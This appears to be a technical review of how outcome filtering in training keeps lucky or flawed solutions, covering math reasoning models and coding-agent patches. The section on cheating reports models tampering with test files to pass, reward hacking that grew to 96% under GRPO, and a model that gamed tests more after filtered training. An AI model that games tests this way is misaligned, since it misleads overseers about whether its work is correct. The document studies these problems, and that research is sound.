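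If u is greater than g, sound attempts score above zero on average and unsound ones below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. With c = 0.2, u = 0.9 and g = 0.1, the average scores are about +1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for unsound ones. Cloning the accepted solutions also makes sound reasoning more common when u is greater than g. In this example, it raises the share of sound attempts from 20% to 69%.

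The average for unsound attempts combines a score of −0.59 for those with a wrong answer and +1.69 for those with a right answer, the same score as a sound solution with a right answer. Training therefore also makes lucky unsound solutions more common relative to unlucky ones, which raises g and narrows the gap that the theorem depends on.

Exact filtering on a fixed set of questions is the extreme case. After the first round, 69% of the new model's solutions are sound and 31% are unsound, but all have the right answer, so they all pass the next round and nothing changes. In the driving example, repeated rounds removed gambles because a fast driver might meet the truck next time, but an unsound solution with the right answer passes every time on the same question. Its reasoning can produce a wrong answer only on other questions, and those help only if the model reasons in similar ways across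 questions.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the sound share keeps rising during training. They expect g to fall as the model's reasoning improves, but the theorem doesn't establish this. They also acknowledge that u may not always exceed g. A mistaken habit from earlier training may happen to give right answers, and GRPO would then reinforce it.

To test the argument, they introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Unlike pass@k, it requires at least one attempt to have both sound reasoning and a right answer. The difference matters when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Some of the coverage that Zhou found models losing during training may therefore have come from lucky guesses.

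Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each solution three times, and the researchers also checked some difficult cases by hand. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k as k increased, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after Qwen2.5-32B's training data ended.

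The benefit was less clear on two easier sets of problems, which the original model could already solve properly within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on a fifth set, Minerva. Many Minerva problems are about physics and have free-form answers, while the training problems were mathematical and had whole-number answers.

The researchers also repeated the training themselves and examined it along the way. The share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately but rose slowly. After 180 steps, nearly every attempt at the easier training questions had the right answer, yet a substantial fraction still had flawed reasoning. One would expect this if training reinforces lucky solutions as strongly as sound ones.

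### Flaws that persist during training

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a solution a *flawed positive* if its final answer is right but at least one step is logically invalid. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, classified 20% to 40% of three models' right answers to a set of math problems as flawed positives. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but flawed positives stayed at around 30% of its right answers.

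Flawed positives may still be useful early in training. A model that can't yet solve a problem properly can learn something from a flawed solution that gets the right answer, and later replace it with a better one. FAPO, the researchers' training method, therefore gives a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a flawed positive and −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward of a group is then its share of sound right answers minus its share of wrong ones. While wrong answers outnumber sound right ones, this average is negative, so a flawed positive scores above it and training encourages it. This reverses once sound right answers outnumber wrong ones.

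A separate model with 4 billion parameters detects the flaws. The researchers trained it on 85,000 solutions in which Qwen3-32B had marked the first error, if any. Running it adds less than 20% to the training time.

With Qwen2.5-32B, FAPO raised the average score on six benchmarks from 51.0 to 54.8, compared with ordinary training. It improved every score, by between 1.8 points on the MATH problems and 6.6 on another set of competition problems. In tests with the 7B model, harsher treatment of flawed positives worked better. The model scored 32.1 when they earned the full reward of 1, 34.6 when they earned 1/3, 36.8 when they earned 0 and 39.6 when they earned −1/3. (The paper's list gives two of these rewards as penalties, but its formula leads to the values here.)

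FAPO also reduced the number of flawed positives. The table shows what percentage of right answers Qwen3-32B classified as flawed positives, and what the researchers found when they read 20 right answers from each model.

| Test | Judge model: ordinary training | Judge model: FAPO | Human check: ordinary training | Human check: FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
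| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Its high share of flawed positives fits the acceptance formula. The ordinary model answered 51% of the questions correctly, and 45.7% of those correct answers came from flawed reasoning. If sound attempts were right 90% of the time, flawed ones must have been right about 34% of the time, somewhat more than the 25% expected from blind guessing.

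The gains show that penalizing flawed positives can improve a model, but they don't isolate the harm that flawed positives cause, because the detector learned from another capable model's judgments and so FAPO gives the trained model information that ordinary training doesn't. Rewarding individual steps can also backfire. In another experiment, the researchers scored each solution by the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was sure of, which made its reasoning less complete.

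### How both results can be true

Wen and colleagues' theorem concerns the share of all attempts that have sound reasoning, while Ding and colleagues report the share of right answers that come from flawed reasoning. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while 30% of right answers still come from flawed reasoning, right answers with sound reasoning triple from 14% to 42% of all attempts. But any given right answer is just as likely as before to come from flawed reasoning.

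This doesn't remove the whole conflict, because Wen and colleagues also found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose. Differences in the models' size and earlier training may explain part of the discrepancy, and so may the studies' different definitions of a flaw. The judge in Wen and colleagues' study decided whether a solution as a whole was sound and complete, while Ding and colleagues asked for the first paragraph with an error. A solution with a mistake that is later corrected might count as sound under the first definition but flawed under the second.

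Some flaws also rarely affect the answer. A model may assert a true fact without justifying it, or skip a step that would have worked. If sound attempts pass 90% of the time and attempts with such a flaw pass 85% of the time, one round of filtering reduces the share of flawed attempts only from 30% to 29%. In Russo's terms, the choice between sound and flawed reasoning has almost no action-influence. The theorem still holds because u is greater than g, but the improvement is too small to notice.

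Training removes a flaw much faster if it often leads to wrong answers. Over time, the flaws that remain tend to be those that seldom cause wrong answers on the training questions. They may still matter on other questions, or to a student who wants to learn from the solution.

Both studies also rely mainly on judge models, which make mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that some judges object to trivial matters, such as an unsimplified fraction. One small model caught 98% of the flawed positives in their benchmark, but about 31% of the solutions it flagged were fine. Qwen3-32B, which they used to measure flaws during training, caught 91%, and only about 15% of its flags were wrong.

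### More attempts bring in more lucky answers

Developers often take more samples when a question is hard, since a model that usually fails may succeed on the tenth attempt. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how trustworthy these late successes are. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then checked 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from. Two judge models checked 1,000 from each group.

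| Attempts needed | False positives: human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be. The same pattern appeared in the larger samples assessed by the two judge models.

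The late solutions are worse because they probably come from questions where sound attempts are rare, and a low c means a high unsound share. Taking more samples brings more of these questions into the training set. On any one question, though, the acceptance formula gives the same unsound share for the first accepted solution as for the eighth.

The judge models missed at least half of the problems that the human experts found, and they disagreed by almost a factor of two. These judges were too lenient, while some in Ding and colleagues' tests were too strict. Measurements of unsound reasoning can therefore depend as much on the judge as on the model that wrote the solutions.

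Rao and colleagues also tested whether taking more samples makes the model worse. Their baseline trains with DPO on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected. It runs for four rounds of 40,000 problems each, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem. The scores below are averages over five math benchmarks.

| Attempts per problem | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 pairs each | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
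|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 57.8 | 56.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored lower when its training pairs came from 16 attempts than when they came from two, even though 16 attempts produced about three times as many pairs. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to lucky guesses and call it the "Luck Trap". But the drop disappeared when every version trained on 5,000 pairs, which suggests that the amount of training may have mattered more than the quality of the examples. The Qwen3 models didn't show the drop. These results come from preference pairs, so they don't directly show what would happen if a model cloned the accepted solutions.

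In another experiment, the researchers deliberately replaced 20% of the correct answers with 0, so that only a wrong solution could pass on those problems. The model found a solution that matched the false answer in 28.1% of cases with 16 attempts, compared with 4.3% with two. Despite the additional false positives, the version with 16 attempts was much better after four rounds, scoring 19.1 compared with 12.7 for the version with two.

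Rao and colleagues' own method, PACE, has the model make only two attempts at first. If both fail, PACE gives the model one failed attempt and the right answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. To catch reasoning that merely leads up to a known answer, PACE removes the answer and checks whether the model can recover it from the reasoning. The corrected solution and a failed one then form a training pair. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.2 with PACE and 21.0 without the recovery check. When the model was given the right answer but not its failed attempt, much as in STaR, it scored 18.0, about the same as the untrained model's 17.9.

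Cloning the corrected solutions without the failed ones did much worse, at 11.0. On their own, the corrected solutions were evidently poor examples for this model to imitate, even though they had passed both checks.

### Testing the harm directly

Concern about unsound solutions in training data predates most of this work. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared models trained on human solutions with models trained on their own filtered attempts. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school math problems. For each model, people then checked the steps in 200 solutions that reached the right answer. In the versions below, each model attempted every test problem 96 times and gave its most common answer.

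| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions, filtered by final answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, then own filtered solutions | 20.2% | 12.1% |

Filtering by final answer gave almost the same accuracy as imitating people, but more of its right answers came from flawed reasoning. The difference is uncertain because the people who checked the steps often disagreed. The rates for the first two rows are 4.8% and 7.9% if a flaw counts only when both checkers saw it, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one checker is enough.

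The last row suggests that the starting model matters. A model that had already learned from human solutions made few flawed attempts, so its filtered examples were probably better. When the researchers started without human solutions, they discarded the examples from earlier rounds because too many contained errors they didn't want the model to imitate.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with the final-answer results it was trained on. Using it to select examples reduced the rate of flawed reasoning to 5.5%. Lucky right answers are hard to predict from the steps, so the model may have learned which kinds of steps usually lead to right answers. They caution that this may depend on the type of problem.

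A direct test of the harm would be to train one model on sound solutions and another on the same number of unsound ones, all with right answers to the same questions. The closest comparisons from 2026 sort solutions by their final answers instead. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) finds that training on solutions with wrong final answers works about as well as training on those with right ones. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 recorded solutions worked better than training on the 421 with right answers, because the filter had removed many long attempts at hard problems. If even solutions with wrong answers can be useful, a minority of unsound solutions among the right ones may do little damage to accuracy. However, these experiments used supervised training on long, detailed solutions, so they don't contradict the gains from FAPO's penalty during reinforcement learning.

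*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison. It fine-tunes a model on all of its solutions with right answers, on only the solution a verifier rates best for each problem, or on a selected mixture. But the results vary a lot between runs. Training on all the solutions gave 60.1% on easy and medium problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another. The same trained model's score could also change by about three points depending on how the software grouped the test questions. FAPO's average gain was 3.8 points, so an experiment would need several training runs of each kind to detect an effect of that size.

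## Coding agents: patches that pass the tests

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code. It submits a *patch*, a set of changes meant to fix a reported problem, and a program then runs the project's unit tests, which check whether the code gives the right results. Running these tests checks more than comparing a single final answer would, but they cover only what the people who wrote them thought of, so a wrong patch can pass, just as invalid reasoning can reach the right number.

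### From passing patches to training data

Most training sets for coding agents follow the format of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues on GitHub. Each task includes a snapshot of the code, a description of the issue and tests that fail until someone fixes the issue. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, prepared 2,438 such tasks and kept 491 runs in which agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote patches that passed the tests. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on those runs raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks checked by people, from 7.0% to 20.6%. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used 3,321 successful runs in the same way, and *Skywork-SWE* (2025) used more than 8,000.

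In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made tasks by breaking working code. They kept each bug that made at least one passing test fail, which gave them about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. Their agents made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, and 36% passed. A model trained on 5,016 of the successful attempts solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

They dropped the other successes because too many came from easy tasks, which are more likely to pass an outcome filter. Yang and colleagues found that repeatedly solved tasks made the trained model worse, so they kept at most three runs per task. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues kept at most two per task, preferring the shortest, and their model did slightly better than one trained on all the successes. *SWE-Master* (2026) leaves out issues that every attempt solved and issues that no attempt solved.

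Adding a model's own successes can also backfire. Pan and colleagues ran their trained 32B model six times on each task and got 868 passing runs, about 6% of its attempts. They then retrained the original model on these and the earlier 491 from stronger agents. It scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, while the model trained on the 491 alone scored 15.3%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for exact success conditioning, which compares a model with the policy that produced its data. This experiment compared it with a model that had imitated only the stronger agents, and the test tasks came from different projects. In a more restrictive agent program, two rounds of training on their own successes raised a 7B model's score from 7.0% to 10.0%, but a 32B model's only from 19.0% to 19.7%.

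### Lucky Passes

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, graded how agents reached their passing patches. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For 47 of the tasks, they had at least five passing runs to use as references, which left 1,815 runs, 1,136 of them passing. Their program then works in three steps:

1. It labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping).
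2. It merges passing runs of the same task, excluding the one being graded, into a branching graph of known solutions.
3. It gives the run a quality score from 0 to 100.

A run can earn up to 25 points for orderly progress, such as reading the code, editing it and then testing the edit, and up to 65 for resembling the reference graph in various ways. Every passing run gets the remaining 10. Passing runs that score 70 or more are "Ideal", those below 47 are "Lucky Passes", and the rest are "Solid". The program classified 229 runs as Ideal, 785 as Solid and 122, or 10.7%, as Lucky Passes. The Lucky Pass rate ranged from 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77% of its attempts, and 18.7% of those were Lucky Passes.

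A decision rule sorted the Lucky Passes into five categories.

| Category | Runs | Share | Average steps | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 15.6% | 3 | Makes a quick edit and never tests it |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 34.4% | 36 | Repeats itself or backtracks until something works |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 33.6% | 12 | Appears to fix only part of the problem |
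| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | 50 | Reads far more than it needs to |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 12.3% | 16 | Solves the problem in an unusual way |

### What the label measures

A Lucky Pass is a run with an untidy or unusual process, and it need not involve luck. A perfectly orderly run that had nothing in common with the reference graph would score 35 and count as Lucky. GPT-5.2-Codex came close to this when working on Sphinx, a documentation tool. It reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but the run scored 37 because it matched only 11% of the reference. Without the "divergent but valid" runs, the overall Lucky Pass rate is 9.4%.

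Those categories are also less certain than their names suggest. "Divergent but valid" contains whatever the other rules didn't catch, and Sahoo and colleagues judged implementations incomplete without running stronger tests. One "brute-force" run began by searching the wrong directory, then found the right file and made a single correct edit. Loops in which the agent undid earlier progress were more common in Ideal runs (48%) than in Lucky ones (18%). Blind retries were about equally common in both, but they wasted 11.4 steps per Lucky run and 2.7 per Ideal run.

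The cut-off of 47 is somewhat arbitrary too. The researchers took it from a pilot study, where it was the value of a related score that best separated passing runs from failing runs. The choice of reference runs also matters. When the researchers rebuilt the graphs from different passing runs, leaving out those by the model being graded, the Lucky rate was 8.3%.

The grades do bear some relation to success. On the related score, which gives no points for passing, a randomly chosen passing run scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time. An agent that works in a disorderly way may therefore be less likely to pass again, but Sahoo and colleagues didn't measure how often the same approach would succeed if repeated. They also didn't train a model on the graded runs, a comparison they leave to future work.

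### Wrong patches, long searches and unusual routes

The label combines problems that need different responses. If weak tests accept a wrong patch, the run is a bad example even if it was tidy. Repeated filtering can't remove it, just as it can't remove unsound solutions that reach the right answer. Finding the error takes stronger tests or a reviewer.

A search that reaches a correct patch by trial and error may be inefficient but still reliable. If each try has a 20% chance of working and the agent can tell when one has worked, it will succeed within ten tries 89% of the time. Cloning such a run could teach a model to persist, but it would also teach the wasted steps. In one run by GPT-4.1 on Django, a web framework, the agent had made the necessary one-line change by its sixth step. It confirmed the fix with tests at step 43, then kept reading directories until step 100. The run used 2.6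 million tokens, but most of the waste came after the fix, so the search for the fix didn't cause it.

A sound but unusual approach needs no correction. Removing it would leave the training set with fewer ways to solve a problem, and over repeated rounds the model could stop using it entirely.

### Rerunning from the same point

Researchers can measure luck more directly in software than on a public road, because a computer can restore a project to an earlier state. To reduce the compute needed for sampling, *SWE-Replay* (2026) returns a recorded run to an intermediate step and lets the agent continue differently from there.

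The same technique could test a suspected Lucky Pass. Engineers could restore the moment just before the successful edit and let the agent continue 20 times. If 18 continuations pass, the earlier work had put the agent in a good position. If only two pass, the agent was lucky to choose that edit, although the edit may still be worth copying. With 20 continuations, the pass rate has a typical error of up to 11 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these cases. An unusual but sound approach would also pass regularly. So could a wrong patch that exploits weak tests, so a high pass rate doesn't show that the code is correct.

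A simpler check is to rerun the tests on the same patch and see whether it still passes. One task, an issue in the Python library Requests, produced 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. Sahoo and colleagues report that two of its passing runs contained no edit to the project's source code. Each SWE-bench task includes tests that fail before the fix, so an unchanged program shouldn't pass. Either the analysis missed an edit or the tests gave the wrong result.

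### When maintainers review passing patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether patches that pass the tests satisfy the people who maintain a project. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests.

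The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the passing patches, depending on the model. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those, so some rejections reflect differences in judgment or changing standards. After adjusting for this, METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the models' passing patches.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so not all the rejected patches were wrong. In an earlier study of 18 tasks, METR (2025) also found that agents often wrote working code that still needed better tests, formatting or general cleanup. Human developers usually revise their patches after feedback, but the agents in the 2026 study had no chance to do so. The newest model tested was Claude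 Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

Maintainers also reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. In terms of the acceptance formula for mathematical solutions, these tests seem to reject sound work only rarely, but they accept a good deal of work that experts would not.

### Cheating in the kept data

Agents can also pass by tampering with the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an arithmetic game in which the true answer is easy to check. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of those, the model had cheated, for example by making the test approve any answer.

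Models trained on these examples hardly ever cheated at first. The researchers then trained them further with GRPO, rewarding them for passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts, although it did not learn to cheat from GRPO alone. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after seeing the examples, so the effect depends on the model.

A small share of cheating can grow quickly because cheats pass so reliably. If a cheat always passes and an honest attempt passes half the time, each round of exact filtering doubles the odds of cheating. Starting from 1.2%, cheats would make up more than half of all attempts after seven rounds. Keeping the test file out of the agent's reach would prevent this trick, but the agent could still write code that satisfies only the cases in a weak test.

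Removing every cheat may not be enough either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to pass tests, even if that meant special-casing incorrect ones. They kept only the solutions that didn't special-case, then trained the model on them without the instruction. The model gamed tests more often than before, perhaps because half of the recorded reasoning still mentioned the test cases. Readers suggested checking this explanation by training on the code alone. The same data reduced gaming in GPT-4.1, which had started with a high rate.

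### Training on all successes or a selection

In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training on all acceptable runs with training on a selection. Their agents did office work, programming and other computer tasks while a simulated user sometimes changed the requirements or edited the files. Of 77,729 runs, 24,732 passed checks on the result and the record of the run. These checks rejected unsupported claims of success but allowed errors that the agent had recovered from.

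The researchers then measured how improbable each run's tokens were under the model they wanted to train, using the average negative log-probability. Among runs of similar length, they kept the middle 70%, dropping those with the highest and lowest averages. The table shows scores out of 100 on ClawEval and ClawMark, and the pass rate on PawBench.

| Model | Training runs | ClawEval | PawBench | ClawMark |
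|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | All | 72.4 | 27.9% | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Selected 70% | 73.0 | 29.4% | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | All | 80.7 | 39.1% | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Selected 70% | 80.8 | 43.0% | 68.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | All | 76.7 | 39.4% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Selected 70% | 76.8 | 40.9% | 56.8 |

The selection improved all nine scores with less data, although the gains on ClawEval were tiny and the table doesn't report variation between training runs. Some acceptable runs are evidently more useful than others. But the selection measures how well a run suits a particular model, and a lucky run can also suit it well, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether lucky runs do harm.

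*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) tests two ways of selecting runs for agents that learn to train other language models. Selecting runs by the agent's behavior gave an overall score of 30.7, compared with 26.1 for selecting them by outcome. The agent trained with the behavior filter completed at least one successful training run in all 12 test settings, while the agent trained with the outcome filter did so in 10. However, the outcome filter led to improvements in eight settings and the behavior filter in seven.

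Other developers already select runs by process. *ClawTrack* (2026) keeps a run only if its result is correct and a grader gives its process at least 0.65 out of 1, because outcome filters can keep what it calls "lucky success". *ZGCM-1* (2026) filtered 277,298 untested coding runs by a quality score alone and kept the top 30,000. The lowest and median scores among those kept were both 97, so the score barely distinguished many of them.

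Keeping only tidy runs can remove useful examples. According to the survey *Terminal Agents* (2026), failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs show how to recover from mistakes more directly than the final successful commands. The survey also cites a study in which runs that inspected the system, acted and verified the result were better training data than runs chosen only because a stronger model had succeeded. A process filter would need to keep the mistakes that an agent noticed and corrected, and remove those that the tests missed.

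## Judging actions by their average result

Picking runs that followed an orderly process is one way to avoid copying luck. Another is to score an action by the average result that follows it, rather than by the result of the recorded attempt. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control average over similar attempts. Other methods estimate the average result of individual actions, using Q or the advantage.

On the road with the blind bend and the junction, a model that clones only the actions with positive advantages always drives slowly and stops to look, so it always arrives. Cloning every action from the drives that arrived raised the success rate only from 81% to 83%. Selecting by advantage leaves out fast driving that happened to end well, and it keeps the slow driving through the bend from drives that later crashed at the junction.

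### Repeating attempts from the same point

The most direct way to get an average is to return to a state, try each action many times and count the successes. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. After n runs of each, the typical error in the difference between their recorded success rates is

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = 0.7/√n

| Runs of each action | Typical error in the difference | Chance that the better action has the better record (ties split evenly) |
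|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points | 67% |
| 50 | 10 points | 84% |
| 135 | 6 points | 95% |
| 270 | 4 points | 99% |

An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 385 runs of each action. Bigger differences take far fewer runs. If the actions succeed 90% and 60% of the time, ten runs of each are enough to identify the better one about 95% of the time. But halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. An attempt also contains many decisions, and comparing two actions at each of 50 steps, with 135 runs of each action, would take 13,500 runs.

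Even a rough average can beat filtering. If a policy chooses the 60% and 50% actions equally often, one round of cloning its successes raises its success rate from 55% to about 55.5%. Trying each action ten times and then always taking the one with the better record gives 56.7% on average. This is riskier, though, because a third of the time it picks the worse action and the policy's success rate drops to 50%.

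### Finding the bad step in a wrong solution

Returning to an earlier state is easy for a language model, since the state is just the text so far. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, used this to find which steps of a solution matter. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on math problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then had a tuned model solve the same problems and trained a fresh copy on up to four of its correct solutions per problem. Training on these filtered solutions worked as well as doubling the original data.

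The improvement stopped when the researchers kept the problems fixed and increased the number of right solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, and on grade-school problems the error rate eventually rose. They blame *spurious steps*, which are wrong or irrelevant but don't prevent a right answer. In one example, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and gets $45 from relatives. The model's solution includes the wrong step that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, but the model doesn't use this number and correctly answers that she is $5 short.

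To test the explanation, Setlur and colleagues inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated the data, and it often wrote more such steps itself.

Their remedy uses wrong solutions:

1. The model writes several wrong solutions to a problem.
2. From each step of a wrong solution, it writes new continuations, which give an estimate of the chance that at least one in five attempts from there will succeed.
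3. The researchers find the first step at which this chance is lowest.
4. They train the model with DPO to prefer a right solution over the wrong one, cut off after that step.

The result was as good as training on eight times the original data. Filtering alone had matched twice the data, so the step estimates contributed about another factor of four. But the error rate fell slowly as data increased. On the researchers' fitted curves, eight times the data reduces the error rate by about 27% on the grade-school problems and 10% on harder ones. Ordinary DPO, which pairs whole right solutions with whole wrong ones, did not improve on the starting model, so the gain came from locating the error and not merely from including failures.

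The estimates depend on which model writes the continuations. A model that has memorized the training problems can write a spurious step and still reach the correct answer nearly every time, so the step looks good on average and training reinforces it. In a small path-finding task, the method stopped helping once the starting model had trained too long on correct solutions.

### Group averages

Many later projects, including the studies by Zhou and by Wen and colleagues, use GRPO, which scores each attempt against its group's average. GRPO also learns from wrong attempts, but without the extra work of restarting from the middle of a solution.

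The group average estimates V(s₀), so subtracting it removes the luck of getting an easy problem. Before any division by the standard deviation, a right answer scores 0.125 if seven of eight attempts succeed and 0.875 if only one does.

But every step in an attempt gets the same score. Suppose the drives along the road with the bend could all start from the same situation. A fast driver who also rolls through the junction and arrives would score 1 − 0.81 = +0.19 for both actions, although their true advantages are −0.09 and −0.10. These errors average out over many drives. Since 72% of fast drives arrive, the mean score for driving fast is 0.72 − 0.81 = −0.09, which equals its true advantage. But a single score typically misses this mean by 0.45, so it takes about 100 fast drives to reduce the typical error in the mean score to half the size of the advantage.

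Longer attempts have more decisions, and chance in each decision adds noise to the scores of the others. This may be one reason flawed steps disappeared so slowly in Wen and colleagues' training runs. FAPO speeds up their removal by using information from a judge model to penalize flawed solutions. Repeated continuations would provide similar information from results alone.

### Learning Q from recordings

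When nobody can return to a state, a critic that estimates Q can combine evidence from many recordings. Its training target for an action is the reward that followed plus its own estimate of the next state's value. Every recorded visit to the junction then improves the estimate of the junction's value, which improves the estimates for driving slowly or fast at the bend.

*Advantage-filtered cloning* uses a critic to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, then clones the action only if its advantage is positive, or gives it a weight that grows with the advantage. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) distinguishes two ways to estimate the advantage. One subtracts V from the return that followed the action. With yes-or-no outcomes, this keeps the same actions as filtering by outcome, because a return of 1 is above V and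 a return of 0 is below it whenever both outcomes are possible. The other subtracts the average Q of the policy's own actions from the Q of the recorded action, so unlike the first, it can reject a fast drive that arrived.

Grigsby and Qi used the second version on simulated robots, with scores up to 1,000. Their hardest mixture had nearly 7 million steps, including 100,000 from expert policies, and poor policies outnumbered experts by 65 to 1. In another data set, every policy averaged below 400. The last column of the table shows results with *prioritized sampling* added, which draws actions with high estimated advantages more often when training the policy.

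| Robot and data | Plain cloning | Advantage filter | Advantage filter with prioritized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, few expert steps | 69 | 502 | 828 |
| Walker, weak policies only | 44 | 467 | 538 |
| Reacher, few expert steps | 17 | 947 | 961 |
| Reacher, weak policies only | 26 | 936 | 945 |
| Quadruped, few expert steps | 99 | 540 | 728 |
| Quadruped, weak policies only | 101 | 393 | 746 |

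The results are most impressive in the rows with only weak policies, because the filter found good moments in attempts that were mostly poor. However, the baseline cloned everything, so the comparison doesn't show how an outcome filter would have done. These simulations also involve little chance, so the experiment tests how well the filter finds rare good actions more than how well it separates luck from skill.

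The paper reports that critics gave more than half of the data a negative advantage, and sometimes 90%, which left few examples in each training batch. Many advantage estimates were so close to zero that random errors decided whether the filter kept the action. Exponential weights were very sensitive to their settings. Of nine settings, one had the best score on one robot (4,509) and the worst on another (26), where the best setting reached 3,622. Prioritized sampling could also hurt performance, reducing the Reacher score from 451 to 137 on data from good policies alone.

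A critic can also be consistently wrong in one direction. Grigsby and Qi built a data set for a car that must gain momentum to climb a hill, in which nine out of ten actions were deliberately bad. With the ordinary advantage filter, the policy cloned the bad actions. They suspect the critic overestimated these actions, which appeared so often in one small region. Prioritized sampling fixed this case, probably because the overestimated advantages were small compared with those of the expert actions.

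### Learning the luck terms too

Pan and Schölkopf estimate luck directly instead of leaving it to average out. Their method, *off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation*, trains functions for the start, skill and luck parts of a return together. Over the recorded attempts, it minimizes the average of

(return − start − total skill − total luck)²

Without other restrictions, the luck function could account for every return by itself. The method therefore requires the skill terms in each state to average zero over the actions of the policy being evaluated, and the luck terms after each action to average zero over the possible next states. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the true values are then the only solution if the recorded policy has some chance of producing every possible transition. The recorded policy can differ from the one being evaluated, and engineers don't need to know its action probabilities.

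The restriction on luck requires some knowledge of what else could have happened. The researchers train another network to sort what follows an action into a limited number of codes. At the blind bend, these codes might stand for "truck" and "no truck". This network needs extra computation and has its own settings to tune.

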